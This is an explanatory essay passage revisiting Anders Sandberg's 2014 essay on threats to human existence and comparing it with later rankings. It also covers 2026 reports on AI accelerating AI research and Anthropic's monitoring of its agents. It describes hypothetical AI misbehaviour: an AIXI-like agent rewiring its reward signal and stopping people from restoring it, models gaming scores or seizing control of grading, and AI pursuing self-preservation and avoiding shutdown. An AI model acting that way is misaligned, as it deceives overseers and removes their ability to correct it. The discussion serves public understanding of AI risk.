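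The example also has a technical flaw. AIXI maximises a reward signal, and paperclips matter to it only as a source of that signal. It might do better by disconnecting the paperclip counter and wiring in a device that always reports success. It would then have no need to make paperclips, but the conclusion about morality would still hold, because it would still have no reason to respect a moral rule and might have a reason to stop people from restoring the old wiring.

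A moral realist, someone who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, can answer in two ways. One answer is that nobody can fully understand that an act is wrong without being moved to avoid it, so AIXI would be processing moral sentences without understanding them. This may be right, but it offers little protection, because a machine that is very good at engineering, persuasion and strategy would be dangerous whether or not it counted as fully intelligent.

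The other answer is more promising for the realist. An agent intelligent enough to transform the world might need to be able to reason about anything, including its own goals, and might then revise them in light of moral truth. AIXI can't do this because of how its inventor defined it. Sandberg's proof doesn't refute this answer, but the realist still has to show that moral reasoning would change what such a system does, and that developers would build one. Many realists also accept that a person can know what is right and not care.

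### The essay's doubts

Sandberg is less sure about superintelligence than about nuclear war. He doesn't know whether rapid and powerful intelligence explosions are possible. Civilisation as a whole may already be improving itself as fast as it can, in which case AI would contribute to that progress without speeding it up. He adds that nobody understands well how dangerous different forms of superintelligence would be or which precautions would work. He therefore says the risk could prove "massive or just a mirage".

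In 2008, six years before the essay, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts over whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. They continued the argument in a live debate in 2011. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across the economy, while Yudkowsky thought that one system could pull far ahead. Sandberg presents both possibilities in his essay without choosing between them.

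He also allows for a danger that doesn't depend on an AI with bad goals. The gap in power might be between the rest of the world and "the people telling it what to do", so an obedient superintelligence could still serve a tyrant. In the Reddit session, Sandberg added that even if researchers could prove one design was safe, they would still have to get everybody to use it. He thought there was a decent chance that AI would be a good thing, provided people could make it friendly.

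### AI that speeds up AI research

In 2014 the idea that AI might improve AI was speculation. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of the company's research its model Claude was doing. Anthropic presents the figures as a way for the public to see how far AI is building its own successors. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

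According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below the top, where the AI does most of a task from a general instruction and a person supervises. None of the work reached full autonomy. Anthropic therefore used its own model to grade its own model. The share of tasks also doesn't measure the share of scientific progress, because the remaining tasks may include the hardest ones.

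A small team from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. The team had access to performance data on unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

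The estimate is rough. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including models from other companies lowers the figure to 1.4. Outsiders also can't check much of the case. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the team had found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

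Other causes can also produce an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four measures, and linked it to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. Reasoning models' abilities rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. People can make such a change of method without any help from AI. METR thinks such other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

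*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI ability grows through better software and more computing power for training. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only software speeds up, software progress has to triple for the total to double. Cotra estimates a speedup of 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.

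Software progress in turn needs researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of their product. With no extra computing power, doubling progress takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the true figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally put it at about 12. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't confirm the estimate, since people are poor judges of their own productivity and the model is very simple.

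Sandberg raised the possibility that progress was already as fast as it could be. These findings suggest that this was probably not true of AI development at one company, but they don't show whether an intelligence explosion will follow. That depends on whether the research labour supplied by better AI keeps outweighing the extra labour needed to find each further improvement. If it does, progress will keep accelerating; otherwise, the pace will level off or fall after a one-time rise. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year.

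None of this measures danger. METR's concurrent *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

### Goals that come from training

In 2014, Sandberg worried about how to explain human values to a machine. Language models have changed this problem. They learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can usually describe what people value, including the implications of a careless wish. The harder task now is to make a model act on that knowledge, because developers train it by rewarding outputs that score well rather than by writing down its goals, and it may learn to pursue something they didn't intend.

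A model trained for high scores might, like AIXI, come to pursue the signal of success instead of what the signal is supposed to measure. That alone would not threaten anyone's survival, since such a model might cheat on a test without seeking power outside it. The danger would be much greater if a far more capable system could raise its score by taking control of the grading.

It is uncertain how well people could detect such a system. IT之家 reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August 2026 and that its automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of them, or at least 20,000. A second monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. Software therefore already does most of the oversight of AI at the company. The low rate of blocked actions might mean that the agents nearly always behave well or that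 the monitor misses things, and the figures alone don't show which.

In a conversation in January 2025, the mathematician Timothy Gowers raised a more basic objection, that an AI would have to want things before it could want to kill everyone. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts his earlier arguments among the first thoughts people have, to which standard answers exist. One answer follows from Sandberg's premises. A chess program needs no feelings to win, and an AI could likewise choose effective steps towards a harmful result without wanting it in the way a person would.

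### How fast it might happen

Many people reconsidered their forecasts after METR published its assessment. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and has called for a pause, though many sceptics remain.

According to Mowshowitz, METR's result surprised its own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's figures on automation. If the trend continued, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining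 tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones.

Patel's date concerns the premises about software and self-improvement, not extinction. Someone could accept it and still expect developers to set the goals well. Speed matters because it determines how long people have to find and correct mistakes. An extra ten years would allow many more rounds of testing on systems that humans can still control.

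### Is the subject still under-researched?

Sandberg called superintelligence "a surprisingly under-researched area". He noted that researchers in the 1950s and 1960s expected it within a generation but hardly looked into safety. At least one, the mathematician I. J. Good, was a partial exception. In 1965 he described an intelligence explosion and wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

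The claim is out of date in 2026. AI companies publish risk reports, and outside evaluators review them. According to Gowers, the risk of extinction from AI suddenly became a hot topic during the autumn. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026, gave up mathematical research to work on AI safety and founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute in September. The effort is arguably still too small for the stakes, or directed at the wrong things. Tsimerman thinks that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more for safety than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

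### Sandberg's view in November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Royal Swedish Academy of Engineering Sciences published Sandberg's essay on the AI race. The main subject is now recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds still better AI. Sandberg describes how language models progressed from completing lines of code to carrying out whole programming projects. He writes that superintelligence is the AI companies' actual goal, even if people outside the industry don't believe it.

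He cites Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent and METR's finding that progress had doubled, though he dates the starting figure of 1 per cent to January, while Anthropic dates it to February. He doesn't take the numbers as proof of a great leap in results, because it is easy to write a lot of unnecessary and inefficient code. He is impressed that a company can start new AI researchers in the cloud quickly and cheaply, without searching for candidates. This point applies the 2014 essay's premise about copying software to a working practice.

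His account of the danger is also fuller, since it includes the step missing from the earlier essay, that an AI with almost any goal has reasons to gather resources, preserve itself and avoid being stopped. He adds that most goals would be very harmful to humanity if pursued far enough. Self-improvement shortens the time between people easily outwitting AI and AI becoming much more capable than they are, and the winner might then take everything. He considers this one of the more likely of several routes to a global AI catastrophe.

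The largest change concerns competition. In 2014 Sandberg wrote about an arms race under nanotechnology but not under superintelligence. Now he writes that those who believe they must win the AI race to keep control of their own future have a strong motive to hurry, even if safety suffers. Two days later the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) made a similar complaint about a single company. Sandberg also mentions Anthropic often, but says this is because it is more open than its competitors. Because of that openness, the best evidence on self-improvement comes from one firm and may not hold for the others.

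Sandberg mentioned misuse only briefly, in brackets, in 2014, but has since made it a separate argument. He writes that nobody has to believe superintelligence is near to see the risks, because AI already extends what people with harmful aims can do. His examples are the Nigerian militant group Boko Haram, hackers and authoritarian states. He also mentions that viruses designed with AI have been shown to work, though the research he cites concerned viruses that infect bacteria. This connects superintelligence with bioengineered pandemics, the third and second threats on his 2014 list.

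Sandberg's discussion of self-improvement does not suggest, as the 2014 essay did, that superintelligence might be a mirage. But he has not turned against AI in general. Two months before that discussion, the Swedish security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden introduced him in *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026) as someone who sees the problems but, unlike many people, is positive about the technology.

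## How the essay spread and how rankings of the threats have changed

### From The Conversation to the Guardian

The Conversation published the essay on 29 May 2014, and the science news site Phys.org republished it in full the same day. The Ecologist, an environmental magazine, ran the list on 31 May, even though it leaves out climate change. The Guardian put the essay on its comment pages on 21 July. io9, a science and science fiction site that is now part of Gizmodo, ran it as *The 5 Biggest Threats To Human Existence*. So did City Monitor (formerly CityMetric), a site about cities. Live Science reprinted highlights of Sandberg's earlier Reddit session.

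These outlets could reprint the essay for free because The Conversation's *Republishing guidelines*, as they stood in September 2014, invited anyone to republish its articles under a Creative Commons licence that required credit and forbade altered versions. Editors could adjust dates, places and house style, but any other change needed the author's permission. Websites had to include an invisible image that counted page views, to show authors roughly how many people they reached and through which publications. The counter could not show whether anyone read to the end. Because a free article by an Oxford researcher is an easy choice for an editor, a long list of reprints is weaker evidence of interest than the same number of commissions would be.

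The Guardian's version of Sandberg's essay omits the opening about Nostradamus and H. G. Wells, the paragraph on how little superintelligence had been researched, and the one about Tegmark and Bostrom's limit on natural catastrophes. Sandberg may well have agreed to the cuts. The caveats before the list remain, and the headings have no numbers, which makes the list look less like a ranking. But Guardian readers did not learn that early AI researchers had hardly looked into safety, which was Sandberg's main reason for thinking that more work on AI was needed.

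City Monitor kept the full argument and illustrated the section on superintelligence with a publicity shot from *Terminator 2*. The picture suggests a machine that hates people, but Sandberg was worried about one that pursues a badly chosen goal.

### A Harvard reading list and a Greek newspaper

In autumn 2015 the essay was on the reading list for a study group run by the security expert Bruce Schneier at Harvard's Berkman Center. Schneier (2015), in *Catastrophic Risk*, announced six Monday sessions, open to students and non-students of any background, on technologies including biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and autonomous drones. He asked whether society is possible once the most extreme individual can kill everyone else, and whether only totalitarian control could prevent that. He also wondered whether humans have never met aliens because every sufficiently advanced species exterminates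 itself.

The essay suits such a course because it covers most of these technologies in a few pages, and Sandberg raises the same question about aliens. It is less useful on Schneier's main question, because Sandberg is as concerned with governments as with lone attackers.

On 2 August 2026 the Greek nationalist newspaper Stoxos posted a translation of the essay under the headline *Είναι απίστευτα κοντά μας... Οι Πέντε Μεγαλύτερες Απειλές Για Την Ανθρώπινη Ύπαρξη* ("It is incredibly close to us... The five greatest threats to human existence"). Nothing in Sandberg's text supports the added claim that the danger is incredibly close. He put the chance of nuclear war at about one in 200 a year and called the current risk of a devastating biological attack low.

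The Greek translation keeps the sentence that introduces the caveats but omits the two paragraphs that contain them and goes straight to nuclear war. Greek readers don't learn that some of the risks may shrink or disappear. The translation also omits the opening's remark about the availability heuristic, which would have been a useful warning under that headline.

The Greek version also contains translation errors. In it, the Cuban crisis nearly turned "to nuclear energy", and the second threat is a pandemic of "biomedical engineering". Stoxos also presents Sandberg as a researcher at Oxford, more than two years after the Future of Humanity Institute closed. The newspaper may have copied an older translation, in which case the cuts may not be its own. A later version of The Conversation's rules still requires the author's approval for material edits, but this offers little protection because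 it depends on republishers following the rule.

### How much the essay mattered

Good evidence shows that the essay was widely republished and used in teaching, but there is no comparable evidence of a change in public opinion or policy. The timing would also make any such change very hard to attribute to the essay.

Stephen Hawking had already warned about AI in the Independent on 1 May 2014, in an article with three other scientists. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared that summer. In early August Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers on Twitter and wrote that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared developing AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. These events could explain any rise in concern about AI that surveys found over the course of 2014.

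Musk's message names Bostrom's book, so it directly connects work done at FHI to a warning that a very large audience saw. No comparable evidence links the essay to a politician, company or campaign. The essay could plausibly still have mattered by reaching people who would never buy a book on superintelligence, and by placing AI among dangers they already took seriously, though this is untested.

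In his history of FHI, Sandberg does not single out the essay. He writes that members wrote many pieces for The Conversation, BBC Future, New Scientist and other outlets, and that journalists wrote even more after interviewing them. The institute never had trouble attracting public interest and often worried about too much exposure, which took up time and sometimes produced "cascades of misunderstanding". In describing how the field formed, Sandberg gives more weight to the institute's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk and the accompanying book. The essay seems to have been one successful item in a steady flow of popular writing, though Sandberg's silence about it is only weak evidence, since he might have thought it immodest to praise his own work.

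### What the rankings asked

Sandberg's order looks unusual beside other rankings of the same threats. The table compares the essay with a survey, a report, a book and a forecasting tournament, whose figures measure different things.

| Ranking | What the figures mean | Nuclear war | Engineered pandemic | AI | Nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Extinction before 2100, median of conference participants | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5% (weapons), 0.5% (accident) |
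| Sandberg, 2014 | Threat to human existence, no period given | Listed first | Listed second | Listed third | Listed fourth |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Extinction or collapse without recovery, within 100 years | 0.005% | 0.01% | 0–10% | 0.01% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 0.1% | about 3% | 10% | No separate figure |
| Tournament, experts, 2023 | Extinction by 2100, median | 0.55% | 1% | 3% | Not asked |
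| Tournament, superforecasters, 2023 | Extinction by 2100, median | 0.074% | 0.01% | 0.38% | Not asked |

Extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so the probability of existential catastrophe must be at least as high as that of extinction. Toby Ord's estimate of 10 per cent for AI includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The table therefore doesn't show that he thought extinction three times as likely as the experts did.

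Comparing threats within each row is safer. Respondents to the 2008 survey rated AI five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The ratio was about 5.5 for the tournament's experts and 5.1 for its superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. This agreement is striking because the three groups' estimates of the risk from AI differ by up to a factor of 13, but it may partly be a coincidence.

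### Why the 2008 survey put nuclear war below AI

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports answers from participants at that year's Oxford conference. For each danger, participants gave their best guess at the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone before 2100. The median answers were 30, 10 and 1 per cent for nuclear war, and 10, 5 and 5 per cent for superintelligent AI.

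The participants therefore thought nuclear war was three times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but a fifth as likely to kill everyone. They expected most nuclear wars to leave survivors. For AI, they gave the same probability to a billion deaths as to extinction.

Pamlin and Armstrong (2015), in *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation*, give a reason for this pattern. They argue that an extremely intelligent system whose motives did not include human survival would be driven to build a world without humans. They call this a unique risk because extinction would be more likely than a lesser disaster. The argument applies only to a system powerful enough to achieve its goals, since a weaker one might do limited damage. They mention AI-enabled warfare separately.

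In 2014 Sandberg's view of nuclear war was still broadly consistent with the survey's. Over the 92 years from 2008 to 2100, his yearly figure gives about a 36 per cent chance of a nuclear war, close to the survey's 30 per cent for one that kills a million people. If between 1 and 10 per cent of such wars caused extinction, as he allowed on Reddit, the risk of extinction over the same period would be roughly 0.4 to 4 per cent, a range that includes the survey's 1 per cent.

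The essay differs from the survey mostly in how Sandberg treated AI. The survey asked about the whole period to 2100, which leaves decades for superintelligence to arrive. Sandberg called nuclear war "still the biggest threat" in 2014, when superintelligence did not exist, and he declined to put a number on the risk from AI. Someone could consistently believe that nuclear war was the greater danger that year and AI the greater danger of the century. The essay would have been clearer if he had said which period he meant.

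The survey results also reflect the views of people who had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes. Sandberg and Bostrom advise treating the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. They also mention unpacking bias, the tendency to give a higher total probability when a question lists the possible causes separately. The survey had no question about unknown threats, although several participants added them.

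### The report on twelve risks

In February 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published Pamlin and Armstrong's report. Armstrong worked at FHI and wrote the chapter on the individual risks. The report covers "infinite impact", its term for outcomes in which all human life ends or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers.

All five of Sandberg's threats are on the list in some form, along with extreme climate change and asteroids, which he left out. The list includes these two because its test for inclusion is different. Pamlin and Armstrong write that none of the twelve risks is likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically cannot. A risk qualifies if it could destabilise society and ecosystems so badly that an infinite impact might follow. Climate change meets this test much more easily than it meets Sandberg's.

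Both the essay and the report leave out gamma-ray bursts because nobody can do anything about them. This shared example more likely comes from discussions within FHI than from one work influencing the other. The report thanks Sandberg among the people who helped with it, a group that included participants in a workshop at FHI in January 2014, four months before the essay.

Pamlin and Armstrong call their probabilities placeholders. Their estimate for AI ranges from 0 to 10 per cent, the highest figure they give for any threat, so they are about as uncertain about AI as Sandberg was in his essay.

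### Ord and the forecasting tournament

In Ord's figures, which come from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the risk from nuclear war is a hundredth of the risk from AI. One of his reasons was that scientists knew of no way a war with existing arsenals would lead to extinction. Sandberg had suggested an indirect route in his essay, but hadn't quantified it there.

By early 2024 Ord thought that nuclear risk had risen. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear arms reduction had withdrawn. He thought climate risk had fallen, because the highest emissions scenarios had become unlikely and scientists had narrowed the range of warming they expected from a given amount of carbon dioxide. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI.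 In AI, for example, language models had learned a great deal about human values, but competition between companies had intensified. He said that none of his original figures had changed much, given how roughly he had rounded them.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. Experts and superforecasters made predictions, exchanged arguments and revised their answers. They estimated the chance of extinction and also of a catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of causing such a catastrophe and AI about 2 per cent, while experts gave nuclear war 8 per cent and AI 12 per cent. As in 2008, the severity of the disaster affected which threat ranked first. Ten of 161 forecasters put the chance of nuclear war causing extinction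 by 2100 at exactly zero, an answer that Sandberg's argument about nuclear winter gives good reason to reject.

Months of discussion barely brought the two groups closer on AI. In 2025 the institute checked the forecasts that had come due. AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups had badly underestimated the pace of progress, the superforecasters more so. This is a reason to put less trust in the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI, though misjudging how fast AI improves doesn't mean they are wrong about that risk.

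Nanotechnology has fallen furthest. It shared first place in 2008, Sandberg put it fourth, and the tournament had no question about it. Specialists already ranked AI at the top in the 2008 survey, before the essay and long before ChatGPT.

On 30 May 2023, nine years after Sandberg's essay, the Center for AI Safety brought a similar view to the wider public with a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI. The statement includes three of Sandberg's five threats, but pandemics and nuclear war appear as examples of dangers readers already take seriously, to make the case that AI is equally serious.
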